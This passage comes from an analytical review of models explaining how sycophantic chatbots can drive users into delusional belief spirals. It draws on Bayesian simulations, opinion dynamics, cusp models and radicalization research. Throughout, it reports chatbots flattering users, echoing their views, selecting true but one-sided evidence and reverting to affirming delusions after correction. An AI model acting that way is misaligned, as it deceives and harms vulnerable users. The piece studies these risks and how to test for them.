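If taken as estimates of *s*, OpenAI's figure of under 6% for GPT-5 would be below the 1/6 threshold and the figure of more than 80% from the logs of people who reported harm would be far above it, but neither measures *s* directly. Agreement also comes in degrees. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate chatbot conversations from 1 (clearly disagreeing with the user) to 9 (strongly agreeing). The average across 30 tasks was on the agreeing side, but such a score can't be converted into a share of fully sycophantic replies.

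### Random errors and selective truths

To separate sycophancy from unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that makes up headlines at random, whatever the user has said. It caused some spirals among naive users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate above 0. Random headlines cancel out on average, so only the impartial replies have a lasting effect on the user's belief. The bot therefore never amplifies a user's bad luck, and there is no tipping point.

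A company might instead stop its chatbot from inventing anything. Chandra and colleagues modeled this with a bot that reports only true headlines but chooses the one that supports the user's view. Among naive users, it caused fewer spirals than the fabricating bot. But even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, it caused significantly more than an impartial bot.

This bot sometimes has to contradict the user. If the user voices the falsehood, the bot can back them unless both headlines favor the truth, so it succeeds 64% of the time. If the user voices the truth, it succeeds 84% of the time. The average change in log-odds per round becomes

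0.405 × [0.2 + 0.48*s*(2*p* − 1)].

A tipping point now exists only when the sycophancy rate is above 5/12, or about 0.42. At a rate of 0.5, the tipping point is 92% confidence in the falsehood, and the chance of ever reaching 99% confidence falls from 31% to 6%. At a rate of 0.8, the tipping point is 76% confidence, and the chance of ever reaching 99% falls from 44% to 12%.

These numbers probably make truthfulness look more protective than it is. For convenience, Chandra and colleagues gave the bot only two headlines to choose from in each round. With ten, it could find a true one to support the falsehood 99% of the time, and it would mislead a naive user almost as much as a bot that lies freely. Real chatbots can search the web for true but one-sided facts.

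*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) argues that a rational person who sees only examples that fit their hypothesis becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths tested this by giving 557 people a classic puzzle in which they had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" learns little from hearing that 8, 10, 12 also fits, because it would fit many other rules too. Feedback from an ordinary language model made people more confident and less likely to find the rule. People given unbiased examples found it five times as often.

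### Users who know about sycophancy

Another obvious remedy is to warn people about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues simulated a warned user who knows exactly how the bot works except for its sycophancy rate, and who at first considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply, the user revises their beliefs about vaccine safety and the bot's sycophancy rate together. If the replies keep matching what the user just said, the user infers a high rate and gives the replies less weight.

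The warning made spirals much rarer than among naive users at every sycophancy rate. On average, warned users learned roughly how sycophantic their bot was, and those with a very sycophantic bot stayed near 50% because they had no source they could trust. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, but became less common from 0.6 upward. Users soon detect a bot that almost always agrees, while a moderately sycophantic one makes enough honest reports to keep their trust.

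Surprisingly, combining the two remedies worked less well than warning users alone. When the bot could report only true headlines, warned users still did better than naive ones, but they were at greater risk than with a bot that made things up. Their risk also kept rising with the sycophancy rate instead of peaking in the middle. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths take longer to detect because they differ less, statistically, from impartial replies. When a user voices the falsehood, an impartial reply supports it 40% of the time, a selective but true reply 64% of the time, and a fabricated reply every time.

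Someone who knows the bot's strategy can still be misled. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow described in 2011. Suppose 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor must report test results honestly but can choose the test. If the test is positive for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, the judge convicts 60 people. The judge knows how the test works but still convicts them, because a positive result does mean a 50% chance of guilt.

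The judge's estimates of guilt are still right on average, and similar logic limits the risk to warned users. Suppose vaccines are safe and a user's picture of the bot is accurate. The user's odds on the falsehood start at 1, then rise in some conversations and fall in others, but their average across conversations stays at 1. If more than one conversation in 99 reached odds of 99 to 1, the average would exceed 1. The risk of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over all the sycophancy rates the user considered possible, is therefore at most about 1%.

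The paper's title covers both naive and warned users, but their risks are very different. A naive user talking to a bot with a sycophancy rate of 0.5 has a 31% chance of eventually spiraling, and most of that danger comes from wrongly trusting the bot. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" is true of the warned user, whose risk rises only slightly. Chandra and colleagues argue that a small increase in risk still matters when a billion people use the product.

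Real people are also unlikely to match the warned user. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic, but they continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite experiments in which some people became more skeptical when they noticed the flattery, while others accepted or even liked it.

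### Other ways that rational people end up far apart

The model builds on older research showing that sound reasoning can produce beliefs that look unreasonable from outside. For example, if one reader thinks a newspaper is right 70% of the time and another thinks it is right 30% of the time, the same article raises one reader's confidence in its claim by as much as it lowers the other's. In the economist Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 model of herds, people who choose one after another sensibly copy those before them and ignore their own information, so the whole group can settle on the worse option.

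In the newspaper example, people disagree because they bring different assumptions to the same evidence. Two users in the Chandra model can start with the same belief, reason in the same way and talk to the same bot, yet become certain of opposite things. They diverge only because of chance in the first few rounds, which the bot's agreement then magnifies. If real spirals work this way, information about users' personalities or histories could only partly predict who is harmed.

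### A starting belief of 50%

A user who starts 50% confident in a false claim already takes it very seriously. Chandra and colleagues note that spirals are less common when users start with a stronger belief in the truth, but they treat this as a detail because the comparisons between bots stay the same. This dependence on the starting belief seriously limits the model as an explanation of delusions. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, a naive user who starts 50% confident in the falsehood has a 44% chance of ever reaching 99% confidence. The chance falls to about 3% for a user who starts at 23%, and to about 1 in 4,000 for one who starts at 8%.

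The model can therefore explain how someone who is unsure whether vaccines are safe becomes certain that they are dangerous, but not how an accountant comes to consider a false universe possible in the first place. That might also require replies that persuade the user far more than a headline would, such as a convincing fake proof.

A user might also reach a false belief because the claim changes during the conversation. In the model, the question stays fixed, but a user may begin with an interesting pattern in some numbers and end with a theory that overturns physics. Suppose the first claim is true and leads to five more, each 90% likely to be true if the one before it is. The chance that all five are true is about 59%. A user who treats each claim as settled before moving to the next would be 90% sure of the last one.

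Replies may also affect people apart from any evidence they provide. Augustin and colleagues suggest that feeling understood and validated can draw people in, whatever the content of the replies. In the Chandra model, by contrast, a compliment has no effect unless it conveys a fact.

### Evidence and replies that aren't independent

In the model, each round brings new headlines, but real conversations often repeat the same few facts in different words. An ideal reasoner would count each fact only once, so one misleading headline would raise their confidence in the falsehood from 50% to 60%, however often the bot repeated it. A user who mistook twelve versions of that headline for twelve separate facts would reach 99%.

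In the model, whether each reply is sycophantic is also random and unaffected by earlier rounds. A real chatbot's replies depend on the earlier ones, as *Technological folie à deux* stresses, so one agreeable reply can make the next more likely. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested language models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash with simulated users. Telling a model to be honest made it push back, but within a few turns it was affirming the user's claims again. The models correctly criticized the same claims when they came up outside the conversation. Luthra thinks the earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction, but he hasn't tested this explanation and ran most of the experiments on a single model.

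Concentrating sycophantic replies in a few conversations raises the risk, even if the average sycophancy rate stays the same. If a tenth of replies are sycophantic and they are spread at random, about 3% of naive users who start at 50% will eventually spiral. If the bot is instead always sycophantic in one conversation out of ten and impartial in the rest, about 6% will. The average rate across millions of chats could therefore be low even if a small number of them are very dangerous.

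Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, replaced the simulated bot with GPT-4o, configured to be highly sycophantic, and kept a user who updates by Bayes' rule. Without any safeguards, the user's confidence passed 90%, their threshold for a spiral, within 30 rounds in every conversation. A real model can therefore supply the replies that the theory requires, at least when configured to do so, but the experiment doesn't show that people would update on those replies by Bayes' rule. In their version with a simulated bot, 53.6% of conversations spiraled at a sycophancy rate of 0.9. The naive-user model would give about 47% for a false belief at the same 90% confidence threshold, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of Chandra and colleagues.

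### A sycophancy rate that changes

The sycophancy rate may also change as the chatbot learns more about the user. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that models mirrored a user's views more, but only when they could accurately infer them from the conversation. Shomik Jain, the lead author, warned that a model's behavior can change over a long period of use and leave the user in an echo chamber.

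Gallacher's *When conformity becomes structural* (2026) extends the Chandra model by adding a feedback loop between the user and the chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti object in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) that Gallacher uses heuristic arguments and case studies to explain how users move from one state to another. They propose their own equations, which have two stable states.

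The formula for the naive user shows why such a loop would matter. At a sycophancy rate of 0.1 there is no tipping point, and a user who is 70% confident in the falsehood drifts back toward the truth. If the bot adapts to the user and the rate rises to 0.5, a tipping point appears at 60%. A user at 70% is already past it and starts to drift toward the falsehood, even though the evidence has not changed. Someone watching only the user's messages would see no cause for the reversal.

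### Evidence from outside the chat

The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the bot. If they also saw one honest headline from elsewhere in every round, of the same quality as the bot's, the tipping point at a sycophancy rate of 0.5 would move from 60% to 80% confidence in the falsehood. With two outside headlines per round, it would disappear. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, removing the tipping point would take almost four per round. Someone who chats for hours a day and has stopped seeing friends is unlikely to get that many.

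Outside evidence can be much stronger than a headline. When Micky Small waited on a beach for a soulmate who didn't come, his absence might have been 20 times as likely if he didn't exist as if he did. It would then have lowered the log-odds that he existed by 3. Eight agreeing replies, each adding 0.405, would have been enough to reverse that drop. The belief could have survived the first trip this way, though this doesn't explain why the second trip was different.

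Friends may be a less independent source of evidence than they seem. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extended the simulation so that the user afterward talks to another person, who takes what the user says at face value. At a high sycophancy rate, warning users cut their rate of delusion from about 45% to nearly zero. But warned users still had 85% to 95% as much effect on the other person's beliefs as naive users did.

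Konigsberg describes this as bias that spreads unnoticed, but his measure also includes cases where nobody believes anything false. He compares the listener's final belief with what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial bot. A warned user who learned nothing, and is still at 50%, can't pass on the truth as a user who learned it from an impartial bot would, so this counts as "contagion".

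Checking the chatbot's answers is another source of outside evidence, but people may check the wrong ones. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised, and users don't know how reliable it is on their topic. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to shift some answers toward what users already believe. Users then have the most need to check the answers that feel right to them. The model also predicts that sycophancy will differ between topics, so a single sycophancy rate for a chatbot may not describe any particular conversation.

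### Perfect memory

The simulated user never forgets, so a headline from round 1 counts as much in round 100 as it did at first. This is why the user's confidence can grow without limit.

Suppose instead that old evidence fades, so a naive user's log-odds shrink by 10% toward zero in every round. Even a bot that always backs the falsehood could add at most 0.405 to the log-odds per round, so confidence in the falsehood would stop rising at about 98%, where fading cancels out each new reply. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, the model is bistable, and the belief settles at either about 93% confidence in the falsehood or about 96% confidence in the truth, rather than running away toward certainty as it does without fading.

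## When opinion models predict a tipping point

The simulated users in the previous section treat every reply as evidence. Most models in opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people influence one another's views, use a simpler rule in which people move part of the way toward the opinions they hear. Researchers built these models to explain why groups agree, split into camps or go to extremes. A user and a chatbot form a group of two, so the models can also show what kinds of influence could make one person's belief tip.

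### What averaging can and can't do

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known rule in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim and gives the chatbot's position a weight of 0.3. The chatbot's replies start at 50%, and the chatbot gives the user's position a weight of 0.8 because it is agreeable. After one round, the user is at 57% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50) and the chatbot is at 58% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50). Each further round shrinks the gap to a tenth of its size, and both settle near 57%.

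The chatbot's opinion shifted more than the user's, but the user still ended up less sure than before. Different weights could not have taken either of them above 60% or below 50%, because an average always lies between the numbers that go into it. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) gives the general result that a connected group converges on a value within the range of its members' first opinions.

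Friedkin and Johnsen added stubbornness to the rule, so people keep giving some weight to the opinion they started with. If the user and the chatbot each give their starting opinion a weight of 20% in every round, their opinions stay between the two starting points and settle at about 58% and 56% without quite agreeing.

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) proved in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* that repeatedly averaging opinions never increases the disagreement in a network, however strongly people prefer like-minded company. An agreeable companion therefore can't make a view more extreme through averaging alone.

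But a chatbot that exaggerates can carry users past their starting views. Suppose its replies are always ten percentage points surer of the claim than the user is. With the same weight of 0.3, the user moves 30% of the way toward each reply, which adds three points per round. The user climbs from 60% to 90% in ten rounds and then approaches 100% more slowly. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated populations where people let an AI system rewrite their statements before others read them. The long-run average opinion shifted in the direction of the system's bias. In the two-party example, however, the user's belief drifts steadily, with no threshold.

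### Ignoring distant opinions

A threshold can appear if people ignore opinions too far from their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 bounded confidence model, people average their opinions only with those within a fixed distance of their own. Because they still only average, no one can move outside the range of starting opinions. But combined with an exaggerating chatbot, this rule can produce a tipping point.

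Suppose the user from the last example also has a friend who is 35% sure of the claim. The user gives the friend a weight of 0.2, but only while their opinions are less than 30 points apart. Below 65%, the user listens to the friend and settles at 50%, where the chatbot adds three points per round and the friend takes three away. Above 65%, only the chatbot influences the user, who climbs toward certainty. One exciting evening that raised the user from 50% to 66% would be enough to start that climb. Once the user was nearly certain, the friend could regain influence only by becoming more than about 70% sure of the false claim.

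The evidence for this rule is mixed. *Opinion dynamics* describes an experiment in which people saw someone else's answer and most often kept their own. Whether they moved depended on how confident each person was, and hardly at all on how far apart the answers were. But in a survey experiment on wealth redistribution, people shifted their views toward peers they felt close to. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which adapts the rule for panels of simulated reviewers, argues against giving everyone the same cutoff because some people are more receptive than others.

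### Biased reading of balanced evidence

Dandekar and colleagues wanted a model in which opinions could become more extreme. They started from *biased assimilation*, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's view and find fault with evidence that doesn't. In a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, people on opposite sides of an issue became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence.

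In the model, *x* is a person's belief in a claim, *s* is the share of the surrounding information that supports it, and *b* is the strength of the bias. If the person gives their current belief a weight of 1, then

new *x* = (*x* + *xᵇs*) / (1 + *xᵇs* + (1 − *x*)*ᵇ*(1 − *s*)).

When *b* is 0, this is plain averaging. When *b* is 2, someone who is 60% sure weights supporting information by 0.36 and opposing information by 0.16. Even if the information is balanced, their belief rises to 62% in one step and eventually to certainty.

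Dandekar and colleagues proved that a tipping point exists whenever *b* is above 1. When *b* is 2, the tipping point is 1 − *s*. For example, if 30% of the information supports the claim, the tipping point is 70%, so a person who starts at 65% ends up rejecting the claim, while one who starts at 75% ends up certain of it. When *b* is below 1, everyone drifts to the same level wherever they start.

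In this version of the model, the information doesn't respond to the user. The user's biased reading amplifies their belief, so a strongly biased user could tip while talking to an impartial chatbot, and a rising belief in a chat log doesn't prove that agreeable replies caused it. Agreeable replies do make tipping easier, though. If the chatbot mirrors the user, so that *s* always equals *x*, the formula has a tipping point at 50% for any bias above zero. A bias too mild to tip a newspaper reader could therefore tip someone using such a chatbot.

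The experiment showed a shift after people saw mixed evidence once. The prediction that their beliefs would eventually reach complete certainty is an extrapolation, and it holds only if the bias stays just as strong each time they see more mixed evidence.

### Sudden changes of attitude

Psychologists have a model of sudden attitude change that predates chatbots. In the *cusp model*, an attitude *X* runs from strongly against (negative) to strongly in favor (positive). It depends on information, which pushes a person toward one side, and on involvement, which is how much the topic matters to them:

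rate of change of *X* = information + involvement × *X* − *X*³.

When involvement is zero, the attitude changes smoothly with the information. At an involvement of 3, someone opposed to a proposal has an attitude of about −1.7 when the information is balanced. As favorable information increases to 2, their attitude rises only to −1, then jumps to +2. When the information returns to balanced, their attitude falls only to +1.7, and it doesn't turn negative again until the information reaches −2. This lag, called hysteresis, grows with involvement because the jumps occur where 27 × information² = 4 × involvement³. At an involvement of 1, information of about 0.4 is enough to cause a jump.

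In the textbook *Complex systems research in Psychology*, van der Maas concludes that new information rarely persuades highly involved people, but when they do change, they change suddenly. Uninvolved people change easily and drift back to "I don't care" once the influence stops. Someone who spends six hours a day discussing a theory with a chatbot is presumably very involved.

*Sudden Transitions in Attitudes* (van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt, 2003) reports the best-known test, which included data from a 1949 study of attitudes to demobilization. Respondents also said how strongly they felt. As the model predicts, attitudes clustered around the middle among people with weak feelings and at opposite ends among those with strong feelings.

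But someone who feels strongly will tend to choose an end of the scale anyway, and van der Maas and colleagues warn that involvement and attitude may be correlated. The prediction also did less well in a much larger test, *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?* (2025), which analyzed five representative surveys from 79 countries. More involved respondents had more extreme attitudes, and the predicted pattern held for COVID-19 vaccines. For political orientation and the European Union, involvement either had no effect or produced patterns that contradicted the model.

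Even a perfect result in such surveys would show only that few involved people hold middling views, not that any of them had suddenly changed their views. Van der Maas acknowledges that anecdotes about sudden conversions are common, but that catching one in repeated measurements of a person's attitude is very hard. The standard software for fitting the model to data, presented in *Fitting the cusp catastrophe in R* (2009), doesn't help with chat logs either, because it requires independent observations and successive messages from one user are not independent.

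An older criticism is that psychologists assume the cusp equation instead of deriving it. *The polarization within and across individuals* (2020) partly answers this. It treats an attitude as a network of elements that influence one another, such as separate beliefs and feelings about a topic, and uses the cusp to approximate how the network behaves. This makes a sudden change more plausible, but it does not show what a chatbot contributes.

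### An equation for the user and the chatbot

Ghosh and colleagues put the chatbot into the equation in June 2026. Their model begins with a user who wavers between a delusional view and an objective one without any help. If *p* is the user's belief in the delusional view, *r*₁ is the rate of moving toward it and *r*₂ is the rate of moving back, then

rate of change of *p* = *r*₁(1 − *p*) − *r*₂*p*.

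Left alone, the user comes to rest at *r*₁/(*r*₁ + *r*₂), which is 50% if the rates are equal. The model tracks log-odds, *H*. A small change in *p* changes *H* by that amount divided by *p*(1 − *p*), so the same wavering becomes

rate of change of *H* = *r*₁(1 + e^−*H*) − *r*₂(1 + e^*H*).

If both rates equal *r*, the right-hand side simplifies to −2*r* sinh *H*, where sinh *H* is (e^*H* − e^−*H*)/2. This term pulls the user's belief back toward 50%. The pull is roughly proportional to *H* near 50% and grows almost exponentially as the user becomes more certain.

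The chatbot adds a push of *aH* in whichever direction the user already leans:

rate of change of *H* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*.

The feedback gain *a* is the product of two numbers, the chatbot's tendency to echo the user and the user's taste for flattery. An echo of 3 and a taste of 0.5 have the same effect as an echo of 1 and a taste of 1.5. If the user has no taste for flattery, the gain is zero, however sycophantic the chatbot is.

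Near 50%, sinh *H* is almost equal to *H*, so the right-hand side is about (*a* − 2*r*)*H*. A small leaning therefore fades if *a* is less than 2*r* and grows if *a* is more than 2*r*. When it grows, 50% is no longer stable, and the belief moves to one side until the pull back, which steepens much faster than the push, balances it. Mathematicians call this change a *pitchfork bifurcation*, because one stable state splits into two with an unstable one between them.

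The resting beliefs have no simple formula but are easy to compute. The table uses *r* = 0.5, so the threshold is *a* = 1. The last column shows how much steady outside evidence for the truth, in log-odds per unit of time, would eliminate the false belief.

| Feedback gain *a* | Resting belief in the false claim | Outside evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% | none |
| 1.1 | 32% or 68% | 0.03 |
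| 1.5 | 16.5% or 83.5% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 5.5% or 94.5% | 2.5 |
| 10.8 | 1% or 99% | 22 |

When the gain is just above the threshold, the user becomes only mildly convinced. The user's belief settles at 99% only if the gain is nearly 10.8, more than ten times the threshold. People in the reported cases often sounded at least that certain, so either their gains were very large or the model pulls users back toward doubt too strongly.

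The equation also predicts that, with constant settings and no noise, a belief that starts slightly above 50% rises slowly, then faster, and then levels off. It can't overshoot and settle back, because a quantity whose rate of change depends only on its current value never reverses direction.

### Users who lean one way

Few users are perfectly balanced between a delusion and reality. Suppose *r*₁ is 0.4 and *r*₂ is 0.6, so the user's belief would settle at 40% without a chatbot. A second, delusional resting level then appears only when the gain exceeds about 1.7. At a gain of 2, the belief can settle at either 7% or 84%, with a tipping point at 61%.

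As the chatbot becomes more sycophantic, this user's belief in the false claim falls from 40% to 7%, because the chatbot echoes their doubts. Only a separate push, such as a convincing fake proof, could carry the user past 61%. A user with the opposite leaning, whose belief would settle at 60% without a chatbot, rises to 93% at the same gain. This rise can be steep but is smooth. A slow increase in sycophancy therefore never causes a sudden jump into delusion in this model, even though Ghosh and colleagues present the model as an explanation of sudden escalation.

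In this model, making a chatbot less sycophantic can suddenly end a false belief. Suppose a fake proof has raised the first user's belief to 84%, and the company then gradually lowers the gain. The belief weakens to 72% as the gain approaches 1.7, and then the delusional resting level disappears and the belief drops to about 9%. This is a *fold*, the point where a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. Restoring the old level of sycophancy wouldn't bring the delusion back. But a company that stopped at a gain of 1.8 would see little improvement.

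### Outside evidence and chance

In the model, outside evidence is a constant push toward the truth. In the balanced case with a gain of 3, increasing the evidence lowers the false belief only from 94.5% to 85% before it collapses to 4%. When the evidence is then removed, the belief rises only to 5.5%. As the table shows, doubling the gain from 1.5 to 3 makes the false belief about seven and a half times as hard to dislodge.

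A brief shock works differently, because it only has to carry the user past the tipping point. If a soulmate's failure to appear on a beach lowered Micky Small's log-odds by 3, as assumed in the previous section, the same shock at a gain of 3 would take a user from 94.5% to 46%. That is below the tipping point, so the belief would keep falling. At a gain of 5, it would take a user from 97% to 64%, which is still above the tipping point, so the belief would recover. A second no-show would then end the belief only if it came before confidence had climbed back to 95%. This could explain why Small's two trips had different effects, but there are no ratings to check it against.

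Ghosh and colleagues also let the quality of the evidence vary at random. In one set of 50 simulated runs with identical settings, all starting close to 50%, some users ended up deluded and others didn't. They therefore suggest a test in which a user starts several separate chats from an uncertain position, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence that matches the lean in each chat, it may be sycophantic.

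Chance can also dislodge a belief that has already settled. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025), a physics paper on systems with feedback, distinguishes tipping caused by noise from tipping caused by conditions that cross a threshold or change too fast. A run of random pushes can move the system from one stable state to another even when conditions stay the same. The system is usually pictured as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each stable state. In the balanced case, the valleys are about 13 times as deep at a gain of 3 as at 1.5, and the typical waiting time for an escape grows exponentially with depth. Heavy noise also blurs hysteresis, because the ball changes valleys before either one disappears.

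A chatbot that picks true but one-sided sources increases the gain, because the sources favor the delusion more strongly as the user's belief in it grows. This increase depends on how much the user trusts the sources, not on how much they like flattery, so a user who knows about sycophancy is still vulnerable, as in the Chandra model. Unlike the Chandra model, this one assumes that such a user is immune to plain flattery.

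### Friends and teachers

The June model includes only a user and a chatbot. In July, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) added other people. Everyone in its simulated network talks to a chatbot and also moves toward the views of their contacts, except for a few well-connected "teachers", who ignore everyone else and grow surer of the truth at a constant rate. Ordinary users start with a shared false belief or drift into one, and the teachers pull the group average down until the delusional resting level disappears.

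Social contact also weakens the chatbot's feedback directly. Even without winning any arguments, a friend who stays at 50% pulls the user back in proportion to *H*, the reverse of the chatbot's push. A pull of strength 0.5 lowers a gain of 1.5 to 1, and in the balanced case the two extreme resting beliefs disappear.

Ghosh and colleagues calculate how long the rescue takes and how best to use a fixed budget, defined as the teachers' share of all social connections multiplied by the speed at which they change their minds. A few fast teachers work better than many slow ones if the teachers start out above the level of delusion at which the group tips, a condition the paper's conclusion omits. If they start out below that level, many slow teachers can work better under the same formula.

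Its first simulations don't show a tipping point. A fold requires the gain, after subtracting the teachers' pull, to be at least 2√(*r*₁*r*₂). With the listed settings (*r*₁ = 0.8, *r*₂ = 0.4), that threshold is 1.13, but the gain is only 1.0. The group therefore has a single resting belief, at about 77% without teachers, and adding teachers lowers it smoothly. Nothing in those settings would trap the group in a delusional state, although the paper describes it as trapped.

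The assumption about influence matters more. In the model, a teacher pulls harder the further their view is from everyone else's, and the teacher's certainty grows without limit. Under the bounded confidence rule, a fast teacher's view would soon be too far from everyone else's for anyone to listen, and patient teachers might do better. The calculation is also least accurate when social influence is weak or when friends mostly know one another. It is therefore least reliable for the person who most needs rescue, someone who has withdrawn from other people to talk to a chatbot.

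### Whether the tipping point is in the users or the equations

Modelers distinguish calibration, which means estimating a model's settings from data, from validation, which means testing its predictions. Neither Ghosh paper calibrates or validates its model with data from people. In the July paper, the theory agrees well with simulations of large networks, but both come from the same equations, so the agreement checks only the algebra and the approximations. Nobody has estimated *a* or *r* from a conversation. The unit of time isn't specified either, so we can't tell from the model whether a belief takes an hour or a month to reach its resting level.

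Ghosh and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that the echo is linear in log-odds, and leave other forms to future work. A linear echo pushes someone who is 99.9% sure one and a half times as hard as someone who is 99% sure, which is odd, since a chatbot can hardly agree more with one than with the other. If the push is instead proportional to 2*p* − 1, as in the small model used earlier to define tipping, it levels off near certainty. With the same strength near 50%, the threshold doesn't change, but the gain needed for a belief to settle at 99% rises from 10.8 to about 25.

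Other changes remove the two resting levels. If the pull back toward 50% were proportional to *H*, as when old evidence fades at a constant rate, a linear echo would either be weaker than that pull at every level of belief or drive the belief toward certainty without limit. If the chatbot pushed equally hard toward the false claim whatever the user thought, there would be one resting level and no tipping point. A description such as "the chatbot agrees and the user becomes surer" fits all of these equations.

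*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) shows how tipping depends on the settings in a model of two people whose efforts to repair misunderstandings can break down. Each round's response is an S-shaped function of the previous one. If the product of two settings is 4 or less, the pair drifts smoothly under all conditions. Above 4, two stable states and hysteresis can appear. The same equation can therefore produce gradual drift or tipping, and only measurement can show whether a real pair's product is above 4.

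Logs alone aren't enough to test this. Researchers would also need ratings of a belief after every round and a separate measure of how strongly each reply supported it. Plotting the next change in log-odds against the current level would show the shape of the feedback. For there to be two stable states, the average change must cross zero three times, which it wouldn't do if the belief simply drifted upward. Ratings taken during breaks from the chatbot would show how strong the pull back toward doubt is. Without the separate measure of the replies, researchers could at best estimate the gain, and couldn't tell whether it came from a very sycophantic chatbot or a user who is very fond of flattery.

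Researchers could also test for a tipping point by deliberately shifting people's beliefs about a harmless claim. They could use one strong argument to put some participants just below the suspected tipping point and others just above it, then give everyone the same chatbot. If there is a tipping point, the two groups' beliefs should move apart. Researchers could test for hysteresis by raising the chatbot's agreeableness step by step and then lowering it again, as long as each step lasted long enough for beliefs to settle.

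Van der Maas describes another kind of test, from research on reaction times. Dutilh and colleagues suspected that people under time pressure either guess or answer carefully, with no stable state in between, so they rewarded participants for getting close to 75% of answers right. Participants did so by switching between guessing and answering carefully. Researchers could likewise try to hold a user's belief at 65% by adjusting the chatbot's replies, then keep the replies' agreeableness constant. If the belief stays near 65%, the middle is stable and the rise was only a fast drift. If it repeatedly moves away, up or down, that would be much better evidence of a tipping point than any curve from a chat log.

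## What research on radicalization and shared delusion suggests about stages

The equations in the previous section track only the strength of a belief and leave out the life of the person who holds it. Terrorism researchers and psychiatrists have tried to describe that life, often as a series of stages leading to an extreme view or a delusion. A stage model is more specific than a slope or a tipping point because it describes particular states, usually in a set order. If chatbot users went through such stages in order, a friend who recognized an early one would know what was likely to come next.

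### Staircases, openings and pyramids

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam proposed the best-known stage model, the "staircase to terrorism", in 2005. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) summarize it in *Understanding Political Radicalization* as a climb in which nobody can skip a floor. People on the ground floor feel unjustly treated, and those on the first look for a way out. On the second floor they are angry at whoever seems responsible, and on the third they accept a morality that justifies terrorism. They join a terrorist group on the fourth and come to see enemy civilians as less than human on the fifth.

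Lygre, Eid and colleagues (2011), in *Terrorism as a process*, screened 2,564 publications for evidence on Moghaddam's staircase model and analyzed 38. They found support for most of the psychological processes that Moghaddam placed on the floors of the staircase, but not for the transitions between floors.

In 2002, Quintan Wiktorowicz studied al-Muhajiroun, a British group that supported jihad, and found a different sequence, also fixed in order. It starts with a *cognitive opening*, when a personal loss, discrimination or anger about the treatment of one's group makes someone receptive to new ideas. The person then meets activists, comes to see the group's leader as the only legitimate authority on Islam, and finally accepts his claim that salvation depends on supporting jihad.

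Wiktorowicz also interviewed people who hadn't joined and people who had left, which few such studies do. According to Fair's review of his book, the non-joiners had cognitive openings too, but they already had a firm grounding in their faith. Openings also recur, and a later one can lead a member to leave if the group's ideology has no answer to a new problem. A crisis therefore seems to make beliefs easier to change without determining which way they change.

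Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, replace stages with three ingredients. One is a quest for personal significance, the desire to matter and be respected. Humiliation, the threat of humiliation or a chance of glory can trigger this quest. The others are an ideology that presents violence as a way to gain significance and a social network that exposes the person to that ideology. The ingredients can come in any order, and the order hardly affects how committed the person becomes. As commitment grows, other goals such as family, comfort and safety lose their value. *Making Violent Extremists*, by Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, adds that the network also makes the ideology seem morally acceptable.

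The evidence mostly concerns the first step. In a survey of 12 Arab countries, Pakistan and Indonesia, people who reported less success in life were more likely to see themselves primarily as members of a nation or religion. In an experiment, participants played a rigged video game that supposedly predicted their intelligence and future success. Those who failed were more likely to choose to work in a group on the next task, which offered a chance to win a chocolate bar. Failure may well push people toward groups, but joining a group is very different from becoming an extremist. McCauley and Moskalenko add that the theory is so general that it is hard to distinguish from an older theory that people become aggressive when their status is lower than they think it should be.

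McCauley and Moskalenko's model separates opinion from action. Their opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathizers and those who justify violence, to those who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from the inactive through legal activists and lawbreakers to terrorists. People can skip levels going up or down. Anger, love for a friend who is already involved, a wish for status or a series of small steps can move someone up, and losing social ties strengthens the other influences. Questionnaires support part of this model by showing that willingness to take legal action and willingness to take illegal action are separate dimensions, a result that McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) still cite in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*.

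### The people who never reach the top

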